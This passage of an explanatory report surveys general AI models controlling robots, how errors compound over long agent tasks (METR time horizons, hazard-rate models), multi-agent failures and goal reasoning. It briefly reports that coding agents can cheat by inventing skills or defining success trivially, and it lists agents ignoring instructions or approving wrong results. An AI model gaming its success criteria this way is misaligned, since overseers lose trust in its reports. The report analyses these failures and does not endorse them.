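Macesanu and colleagues tried Astra on the easiest task in their own collection, putting a square on a peg, which requires precision, and on the hardest, sorting several items into their containers, which takes many steps. Astra controlled a two-armed robot directly and attempted each task five times without demonstrations and five times with them.

With or without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in one of five attempts at the peg task and never at sorting. It always identified the right objects. In one peg attempt, the square pushed the peg out of position, and Astra detected this and reached further. Its main problems were slow responses and poor fine control, including difficulty choosing a grasp that suited an object's shape.

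Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate well. A system that succeeds 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. The pilot is better evidence of how Astra fails than of how often. Macesanu and colleagues' own VLA, trained on seven hours of data from the same robot, was also unreliable, succeeding in 23.8% of attempts at eight unfamiliar tasks.

Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI systems, got a much better result from Astra on simpler tasks. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared two ways to use the model with a two-armed robot. In the classical approach, Astra wrote a program in advance. The program used SAM 3, a specialist model that finds the outlines of objects in images, then built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned the arm's path. In the other approach, Astra looked at the images and controlled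 the movement during the task.

The robot had to pick up a named object, one of three, and put it in the correct one of two containers. Direct control succeeded in 18 of 20 scenes and the program in 6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But this was a company's own test of one robot and one version of the program, and another program might have done much better.

The program usually found the right object but failed on unusual shapes, such as clamps, because Astra hadn't prepared for them when it wrote the code. Direct control let the model respond to the object it saw. The test therefore shows one advantage of having a general model present during the task, but because Astra also wrote the classical program, it doesn't show that human engineers' programs are worse.

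Toropov also had Astra choose from predefined movements by reading their descriptions. Astra succeeded only 25% of the time, even on an easier test with one object and one container. An orchestrator can do worse than a general model without specialists if its own specialists don't suit the object.

### Writing a program for a robot dog

Claude has become much faster at programming robots but still has trouble with delicate control. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1 and the other only the internet. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment in *Project Fetch* with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher connected the computer, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

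Opus 4.7 connected to the robot's camera and laser sensor, wrote a program that let a person steer the robot, tracked the robot's path and detected the ball. These five tasks took an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 264 minutes, and the team without Claude hadn't finished them all. Opus 4.7 also wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth of the 10,309 lines written by the team with Claude.

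It still couldn't write a program to bring the ball back. The robot got behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but didn't control it well enough. To guide a rolling ball, a program has to detect where the last push sent it and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to write such a program, so the robot was capable of the task.

Claude's speed on the first five tasks is strong evidence that a general model can connect existing parts quickly, but weaker evidence that it can replace them, because Claude didn't have to write the low-level controller that moves the robot's legs. The human teams were also beginners, so Claude's advantage over professional roboticists would probably be smaller.

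General models also depended on human-built parts in a separate test. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that researchers from Nvidia and several universities asked twelve models to write robot programs. In a single attempt, no model matched the reliability of programs written by people, and the models did badly without functions that people had designed.

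### Graph-as-Policy

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues at Nvidia and Bosch, address this problem by giving the models a library of 51 skills. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GaP*, call their method Graph-as-Policy. The library includes specialists that find objects in images, propose grasps and plan movements around obstacles. Coding agents, which are general models that write and test software, connect these skills in a graph:

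1. One agent divides a task, such as making popcorn, into parts like turning the knob and picking up the pan.
2. Other agents build a small graph for each part. Each node does one operation, such as taking a camera image, and declares the type of data it accepts and returns.
3. The first agent joins the small graphs into one.
4. The agents run the graph in simulation with objects in different positions, find where it fails and revise it until the results stop improving.
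5. A separate program runs the finished graph on the robot without the agents.

This design keeps the specialists and removes the general model from the robot while the robot is working, which is the opposite of absorbing the specialists' abilities into one model.

The agents score each graph by a weighted sum of success and throughput, where throughput is the success rate divided by the time per attempt. Suppose one graph succeeds 95% of the time and takes 20 seconds, while another succeeds 99% of the time and takes 24 seconds. The first completes 171 tasks an hour and the second about 149. A factory might prefer the first if failures do little harm and the second if each failure breaks something.

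Coding agents can also cheat, for example by inventing a skill that doesn't exist or defining success so that it is trivial to achieve. Chen and colleagues reduce the incentive to do this by separating graph building from testing.

A summary of *GaP* on Hugging Face gives success rates of 93% to 99%, while VLAs fell to about 20% when the positions of objects varied. But Graph-as-Policy was given information that a household robot would often lack, because *GaP* assumes a fixed workspace, known objects and a known range of starting positions. The method would suit a robot that packs similar boxes at the same pharmacy bench all day better than one that visits the pharmacy once a month.

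In November 2026, Berkeley announced a test with Astra that relaxed one of these assumptions. The Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 reports in *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (2026) that researchers gave Astra a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, Astra built a simulation that included how the sponge changed shape under pressure. It then wrote a control program and improved it in the simulation, and the program worked on the real robot. In one trial, the robot knocked the rod over because the program relied on a wrong estimate of its weight. The researchers gave Astra a video of the failure so that it could correct both the simulation and the program.

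Ambi Robotics also used the approach to analyse data from its parcel-sorting robots and update their behaviour. The update runs on about 30% of the company's American robots and lets each one sort over 15,000 more parcels a year, or roughly 41 a day. If a robot already sorts 5,000 a day, the gain is less than 1%, though that can still matter across a large fleet.

Ken Goldberg, who leads the Berkeley research, argues in Alto Adige's *Al via i programmi di IA per controllare i robot* that engineers can read such programs to adjust and check them. A chain of separate modules has the same advantage in a driving system.

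### Training a new specialist

A general model can also write the software that trains a new policy. This comes closest to Drexler's proposal of a service that develops other services. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, in which coding agents ran experiments on eight robot stations. With some human feedback, the agents first wrote software to reset each experiment and judge whether each attempt succeeded. They then read research papers, chose training methods, changed the code and shared successful changes with one another.

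The resulting policies succeeded up to 99% of the time on tasks such as cutting a cable tie. In Push-T, where the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position, eight agents needed about two hours to reach full success, while one agent needed five. But two of the three coding agents the researchers compared on this task failed on the real robot after succeeding in simulation.

ENPIRE shows that engineers don't have to do all the work of making a specialist themselves, but the method still produces a specialist, so it isn't evidence that robots can do without them. A household agent could use the same method for the child-resistant cap if it had a robot to practise with, a supply of bottles and a few hours. That would probably take longer than it would take the resident to open the bottle herself.

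### Breadth against speed, cost and connection

Isola argues that general models could spread abilities through robotics much faster than specialists can, because a new ability could reach every connected robot at once. Most robots now run a model on board, which engineers adapt to each type of machine. A general model on a remote server can control many types, and AI companies have already built the infrastructure to run it. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but his argument does not require any of them to become the best at anything.

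The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra on RoboDojo supports this. A household robot that already used a general model could have received the improvement at once. But fast updates also remove a safeguard. Isola observes that adding AI to a robot is currently a deliberate engineering choice that takes substantial effort. If a remote model changes overnight, a machine might gain new abilities before anyone has tested them on it. Zhang and colleagues' damaged equipment shows why such testing matters.

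The most obvious objection is that a general model can be much slower. Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could put a block in a bowl covered by a piece of paper, but Understanding Robots reports that it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. That delay might not matter for a robot tidying an empty room at night, but it would hold up the queue at a pharmacy counter.

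Cost is another problem. Toropov's trials with direct control cost about $5 each. At that price, a household robot that moved 30 objects a day would cost $150 a day, or almost $55,000 a year. Prices may fall quickly, and a robot could save money by using the general model only for unfamiliar objects, but it would then need a cheaper specialist for the familiar ones.

A robot that relies on a general model also depends on a network connection, because the model is too large to carry. Outside estimates put models like Astra at trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters would take 1,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.3 gigabytes for $\pi_0$. Some tasks, such as putting away the tablets, can wait if the connection drops. But a robot carrying a glass or walking downstairs needs a local model, as a car does in a tunnel.

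Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually both reason and move well. The tests so far support the narrower claim that a general model can replace a learned policy for slow, simple handling of varied objects, while learned policies are still better at many precise or fast movements. In Galbot's tests, similarly, hybrid control helped with some tasks and Astra did better alone on others.

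### Specialists that are becoming general

Specialist robot models can also do a growing range of tasks. In August 2026, the companies Generalist and Skild each showed a model that could complete a task after a single human demonstration, according to Understanding Robots. When Generalist's GEN-1.5 had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper without being told to. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, thinks its models are now learning to generalise from physical data as well as from the language model they build on.

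If he is right, the household agent could use one physical model that learns from watching the resident open a bottle. It might not need a separate policy for each kind of cap, or a model as large as Astra to move its fingers. However, these are companies' demonstrations of their own products. VICTR reports more modest results. Supplying demonstrations that matched the robot's progress raised its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 6.2% to 23.8%, so it still failed more than three-quarters of the time.

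Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects the remaining steps to be quick. He argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once a robot can reliably perform dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to combine them into complex tasks. He sees dexterity as the missing part, which is consistent with most of the tests of Astra. He also assumes that actions stay reliable when a robot does many of them in a row.

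ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, describes general-purpose robotics as "still a long way off" and says roboticists disagree about how to get there. Macesanu and colleagues suggest a combination in which developers train small models to imitate large ones, so that a robot can respond quickly without a network connection. A general model would then supply the training examples for a specialist, whereas Gato learned from specialists' examples.

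## How errors add up over long tasks

A robot that seldom fails at one action can still fail often at a long series of them, but Gajewski's forecast assumes it won't. A robot that drops one bag in twenty is fairly good at picking up bags. But the errand also requires a phone call, a drive, a search, a payment and opening a cabinet door, and a failure at any step can leave the resident without her tablets.

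### Ten steps and one retry

Suppose an errand has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before it, and the errand succeeds only if every step does. The chance of success is then

$$P = p^n.$$

If a robot has an independent 95% chance of completing each step, it will complete all ten steps of a task about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and all hundred steps of a longer task less than 1% of the time. To complete the hundred-step task 90% of the time, it could fail only about one step in 950.

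Now suppose the robot notices a fraction $d$ of its failures and tries each of those steps once more. Each step succeeds with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and retries once, with the same chance of success, when it detects a failure. If it detects 80% of failures, the probability of completing a step is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$, and ten steps succeed about 89% of the time. If it detected no failures, the robot would have to cut its failures from 5% of steps to 1.2% to do as well.

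A clumsy robot that checks its work can complete long tasks more reliably than a skilful one that doesn't. If a robot fails at 10% of steps but notices 95% of those failures and retries each once, it completes ten steps 86% of the time. A robot that fails at only 3% of steps but never notices completes them 74% of the time. Checking may be easier to build than skilful movement, since reading the label on a bag takes less dexterity than grasping it, but general models often misjudge whether a physical step is finished.

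False alarms do less harm here than when Claude overruled a robot policy, because a robot that repeats a step is as likely to succeed as it was the first time. Checking therefore helps as long as the robot is more likely to flag a failed step than a successful one and can start the second attempt from the same position as the first. It can't do that if, for example, it has already torn the bag it was handling.

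The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the robot uses its turning policy on a child-resistant cap, the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. If such failures mean that retries work only half the time, each step succeeds 97% of the time, and all ten steps succeed 74% of the time instead of 89%.

Failures can also spread, as the wrong street did from the dialogue system to the car. But failures that cluster can make long errands more reliable than $p^n$. If a dirty camera ruins every step on one day in twenty and nothing goes wrong on the other days, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole errand. A developer who tests steps separately and multiplies their success rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate the errand's reliability.

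### METR's time horizon

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure how success falls with a task's length instead. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes each task's length. Experts estimate the length of some others. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that has the form

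$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

$S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$ and about a seventh when $\beta = 0.7$. Both horizons are measured by how long the task takes a person. Agents typically finish several times faster when they succeed.

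Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because METR can estimate a model's limit only if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

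The horizon is much shorter at 80% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is plainly right about the household agent, because nobody would trust a robot that brings the tablets only half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

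METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

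The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

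### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord asked why an agent that can do an 8-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two shorter ones in a row. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that agents have a constant *hazard rate*, which means the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that they haven't failed yet. This is the $p^n$ model with very small steps:

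$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon $h$ then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In this model, the horizon for any other success rate $q$ is $h \ln q / \ln 0.5$. For 80% success, this is about a third of the 50% horizon.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fit roughly as well as METR's own curves, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, while METR measured 0.25. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

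Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, to the same kind of data:

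$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely, and the shape $\kappa$ sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant when $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $\kappa$ is lower. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result and withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

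The shape of the curve makes an enormous difference to an agent that has to be reliable. The table shows the task lengths that an agent with a 12-hour horizon could manage under each model:

| Required success | Constant hazard | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

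METR's curve gives yet another set of values. Hamilton found that it fit about as well as the Weibull curve, with each fitting better for seven models. Ord notes that the two curves give task lengths that differ by a factor of 20 at 99% success, so nobody knows how long a task these agents could do with the reliability that much useful work requires.

### Whether the danger really falls during a task

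A falling hazard curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard ones and 4 hours on the easy ones. It succeeds at 6% of hard one-hour tasks and 84% of easy ones, or 45% overall. For two-hour tasks the average is 36%, far above the 20% that a constant hazard would predict from the one-hour result. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

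Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single curve of success against task length can't rule it out, however precise the data. The curves Hamilton fitted are compatible even with a hazard that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. Two separate hours are riskier than one continuous two-hour task if the hazard falls, because the agent has to get through the dangerous beginning twice, and safer if the hazard rises.

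When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the results suggested a rising one. In the newer dataset, that evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed. The method also requires strong assumptions, such as that attempts at the same task are independent. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Even a rising hazard wouldn't prove that mistakes compound, because it could mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

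Tasks differ a great deal in how reliably an agent can do them. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries therefore help less than they would if failures were independent. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. With independent failures, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With these tasks, the figure is only 62.5%, because retrying doesn't help with the third at which the agent always fails.

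### Software tests and other work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and results that software can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them unrealistic, and lists limitations that METR acknowledges, such as having few tasks in which mistakes have serious consequences. A programmer can usually run the code, see an error and try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass bottle.

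The horizons measure how much programming an agent can do, so they are a poor guide to how well it can drive or handle objects. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may be unable to open a child-resistant cap, which takes a person a few seconds. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

Even in AI research, real work seems harder than the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's coding agents completed actual research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, which were far shorter than the horizons on METR's chart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the chart badly overstates what agents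 can do in practice. OpenAI's and METR's tasks aren't directly comparable, though METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

OpenAI's figures also show the effect of mixing tasks. If the chance of failure per unit of time were constant, doubling the length of a task would reduce a 46% success rate to about 21%, but the agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks. This could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task, or that some kinds of work are much easier for them. The second explanation has some support, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

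### Dividing the work among several agents

To reduce errors, a developer might split a task among several agents, with one to plan, another to act and a third to check. Checking can help a great deal, as the separate verifier in HumanCLAW did, but information can be lost each time one agent hands work to another.

If a ten-step task needs four handoffs between agents, and each handoff preserves everything that matters 97% of the time, all four succeed only 89% of the time. If a single agent completes 95% of steps, each agent in the team would have to complete more than 96% of its steps to match the single agent's success rate on the whole task.

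Cemri and colleagues studied how teams of language-model agents fail and published the results in 2025 as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In an early version, experts examined how five open-source systems handled 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes. The study later grew to 1,642 records from seven systems, with a language model assigning the labels, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

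| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its instructions | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent goes ahead without asking about something unclear | 32.3% |
| Verification | An agent approves a wrong result | 23.5% |

The shares come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reports applying the taxonomy to its own agents' runs. Cemri and colleagues also tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and changing how they worked together, but this wasn't enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they argue that better models won't be enough either, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

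*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such failures among agents that jointly estimated probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Classifying failures can't show whether one agent would have done better, since a single agent can also ignore instructions or approve a wrong result. Some studies leave out successes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same problems occur in discussions that reach a correct one.

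### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The paper defines a single agent as one model that does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one loop, even if it uses tools or reviews its own work. In the teams, agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or used both a coordinator and direct talk. The study tested 180 combinations of models, arrangements and tasks, and kept the tools and computing budgets comparable to make the comparison fair.

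The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. In web research, a team whose agents talked directly to one another scored about 9% higher than a single agent, while a team with a coordinator scored almost the same as one. In a game-based planning task that required crafting objects in the right order, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

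Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can examine a company's costs while another examines its sales. In the crafting game, each step changes which materials are left, so the next step depends on the latest state. Dividing the work gives each agent a smaller share of the computing budget, and each must use part of its share for messages instead of reasoning. Teams also tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds for newer models, teams will become less useful as individual agents improve.

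Evidence from 2026 gives this some support. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that earlier principles for agent teams came from tests without a user. The researchers published their plan in advance and tested the principles in settings where the user can also act, as a resident can at home. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes a team. DynaFlow is consistent with this conclusion, since delegation hurt the model before training and, except in web search, helped it little afterwards.

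Agents can also work on the same problem and vote, which works well for short, self-contained questions. If three agents each have an 80% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. On the GPT-5 tasks above, a vote among three copies would leave the success rate at 50%, because it would not change the result on tasks that always succeed or always fail and would not help on tasks with a 50% chance of success.

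Teams of agents can save time even when they don't improve accuracy. In ENPIRE, eight coding agents trained a robot policy about 2.5 times as fast as one did. That speedup is worthwhile if time matters more than computing costs.

In the medicine errand, several agents could phone different pharmacies at once to find one that has the tablets in stock. The calls don't depend on each other, and the orchestrator can compare the answers. But only one agent should place an order, to avoid duplicates. The drive, the search at the counter and the trip home have to happen in order, and each depends on what happened before, so a single agent with a separate checker is probably the better choice for them.

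## What it takes for a machine to choose its own tasks

An agent with a good checker could fetch the tablets reliably, but it also needs a goal before it will start. People can either supply the goal or leave some of the choice to the machine.

### Four levels of choice

| Level | What people supply | What the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing steps | A task | The actions |
| Ordering a list | Several tasks | Which to do next |
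| Creating tasks | A standing mandate | The tasks, and what counts as finishing them |
| Adopting aims | Nothing that implies the aim | The aim itself |

Most research on agents is about how they choose steps toward a goal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard setting, in which the agent receives a goal and scores 1 for achieving it and 0 otherwise. An agent that creates tasks has to produce the goal itself from its mandate, and one that adopts aims would also change the mandate.

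A thermostat chooses, at most, the steps toward a task. The owner sets the temperature, and the manufacturer wrote the rule that turns the heating on. Adding a thousand rules for other situations wouldn't make it an agent that creates tasks. David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory gives the reason in *Goal Reasoning* (2018): if designers supply a complete function from situations to goals, $F_g: S \to G$, the machine only has to look up the goal. But every deterministic program computes some function of this kind, so the distinction depends on whether the designers worked out the goals beforehand.

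A scheduled job that backs up a family's photos at 3 a.m. doesn't choose its own task, because the owner fixed the task, the steps and the time. If the program kept a queue and ran the most overdue job first, it would only be ordering tasks it had been given.

The medicine errand can belong to any of the first three levels. If the resident asks for her tablets, the agent only chooses the steps. If she leaves a note that mentions tablets, laundry and plants, it also decides which task to do first. If its only instruction is to look after the household, it has to create the task itself.

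An agent that drops a task it judges pointless is harder to classify. Suppose the robot is on its way to the pharmacy when the doctor's office calls to say that the resident should stop taking the tablets. Turning back would serve the mandate better than finishing the errand. Programmers have long given agents the ability to drop tasks. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, which concerns agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, lists dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming goals among the operations in the literature.

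Dropping the errand would suggest that the agent has its own aim only if nothing in the mandate supported the decision. Even then, a fault or the developer's safety training could explain it, as safety training might explain why Astra refused to drive in an empty car park. Testers could check by changing the facts. If the doctor renews the prescription and the robot sets out again, it is probably still following its mandate.

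### From a mismatch to a goal

Goal reasoning is the study of agents that deliberate about which goals to pursue and change them when circumstances change. Aha recommends it where a human operator isn't always available and nobody can list the right goal for every situation in advance. One version, goal-driven autonomy, has four steps. Suppose a box held 28 tablets two weeks ago and the resident takes one a day. There should be 14 left, but a robot counts only 4.

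1. The agent compares what it expected with what it observes. There should be 14 tablets, so 10 are missing.
2. It looks for an explanation. The doctor may have raised the dose, the resident may have packed ten tablets for a trip, or a visiting child may have swallowed them.
3. It forms a goal that suits the explanation. A higher dose calls for an earlier refill, and a child who may have swallowed tablets calls for an ambulance.
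4. It ranks the new goal against the ones it already has, and a planner works out the steps for the winner.

The explanation matters because the same tablet count can justify an emergency call or no action. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues argue in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* that an agent must learn to tell which anomalies are problems. Ten tablets in a suitcase, for example, are an anomaly but not a problem.

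This method fails on the ordinary errand. After 24 days, the agent expects four tablets and counts four, so there is no mismatch and it forms no goal. The agent also needs a condition to maintain, such as having a tablet for every day, and a forecast of when that condition will fail.

An air-combat agent that Aha describes similarly scores how well its situation satisfies several desires, such as staying safe, and treats low fuel as a reason to reconsider its goal. In 200 simulated battles against an agent that experts had helped to design, it won 165 and lost 5. The two agents differed in many ways, so this result doesn't show how much choosing goals contributed to its wins.

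Aha's group also tested goal-driven autonomy on a small underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. Its task was to survey an area and return. During the survey, the researchers simulated a passing ship, which in some trials sent out sonar pings as if searching for the vehicle. The vehicle was supposed to ignore engine noise alone, but retreat from the pings and resume the survey once they stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all 6 in the water.

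These trials show that the method can run on a cheap vehicle's computer. They show less about creating tasks, because the researchers had already decided that pings should lead to a retreat and had written rules that set each goal's priority. By Aha's own criterion, that comes close to looking up the answer. The explanation step did require some reasoning, though, since the vehicle had to infer a hostile ship from a sound.

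### Spacecraft that choose what to look at

Space agencies had a strong reason to let machines make some of these choices. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and controllers typically send a rover its instructions once a Martian day, so it has no operator for most of the day.

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1. Controllers on Earth sent it goals, and it planned the steps on board. When they simulated a thruster that wouldn't fire, the program switched to a way of steering that didn't need it. A timing fault froze part of the program, so controllers had to end the first run early. Remote Agent could replan freely, but it didn't choose its own goals.

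The satellite Earth Observing-1 could add tasks to its own schedule. From 2003, its Autonomous Sciencecraft software searched new images for volcanic eruptions, floods and changes in ice. If it found an eruption, it could schedule another observation of the same volcano and drop a less important one to make room.

Since 2016, the Curiosity rover on Mars has used a program called AEGIS to pick targets for an instrument that fires a laser at rocks and analyses the resulting light. AEGIS finds rocks in a camera image and chooses the one that best fits a description from the mission's scientists. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that across 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without such targeting.

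Nobody on Earth had seen those rocks when the rover chose them, so AEGIS creates specific tasks that no person listed. But it creates them from a template. Scientists decided what makes a rock interesting, and AEGIS would not favor a stranger, more important rock that didn't fit their description. A household agent built this way could reorder any medicine that was running low, including one nobody had mentioned, but it would never decide to fix a loose stair carpet.

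### Practising what improves

Intrinsic motivation is an attempt to get goals from the agent's own learning, so that designers don't have to describe every interesting thing. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. Early systems rewarded an agent for observations it failed to predict. This led to the "noisy TV" problem. An agent watching random static on a screen can never predict the next image, so it keeps getting rewards but learns nothing.

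Later systems reward improvement instead. The *learning progress* on a task $g$ is the recent success rate minus an earlier one:

$$\mathrm{LP}(g) = p_{\text{recent}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g).$$

What the agent really needs is the improvement that further practice would bring. It can't measure that beforehand, so past improvement has to stand in for it, as Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAGELLAN*. Suppose the household robot has tried three tasks 40 times each:

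| Task | First 20 attempts | Last 20 attempts | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a paper bag | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Opening a child-resistant cap | 10% | 45% | 0.35 |
| Opening a locked cabinet without the key | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The robot should practise with the cap. Choosing the task with the most failures would keep it pulling at the locked cabinet forever, and choosing the one with the most successes would keep it lifting bags. Learning progress gives the mastered task and the impossible one the same low score. In practice the scores may not be exactly zero, because luck could move the measured success rate for bags by 5 or 10 points between the two sets of attempts.

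A robot that practised only the cap would never find out that somebody had since left a key in the cabinet. Gaven and colleagues therefore have their agent choose every task at random at first, then reduce the random share to 20% as training goes on. With the three tasks above, the cap would eventually get about 87% of the practice and each of the other two about 7%.

Agents can also get worse at a task. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), learning-progress methods prioritise the tasks on which performance has improved or deteriorated most. If the robot's success with bags fell from 95% to 60%, the absolute value of its learning progress would be 0.35, so it would practise bags as often as caps.

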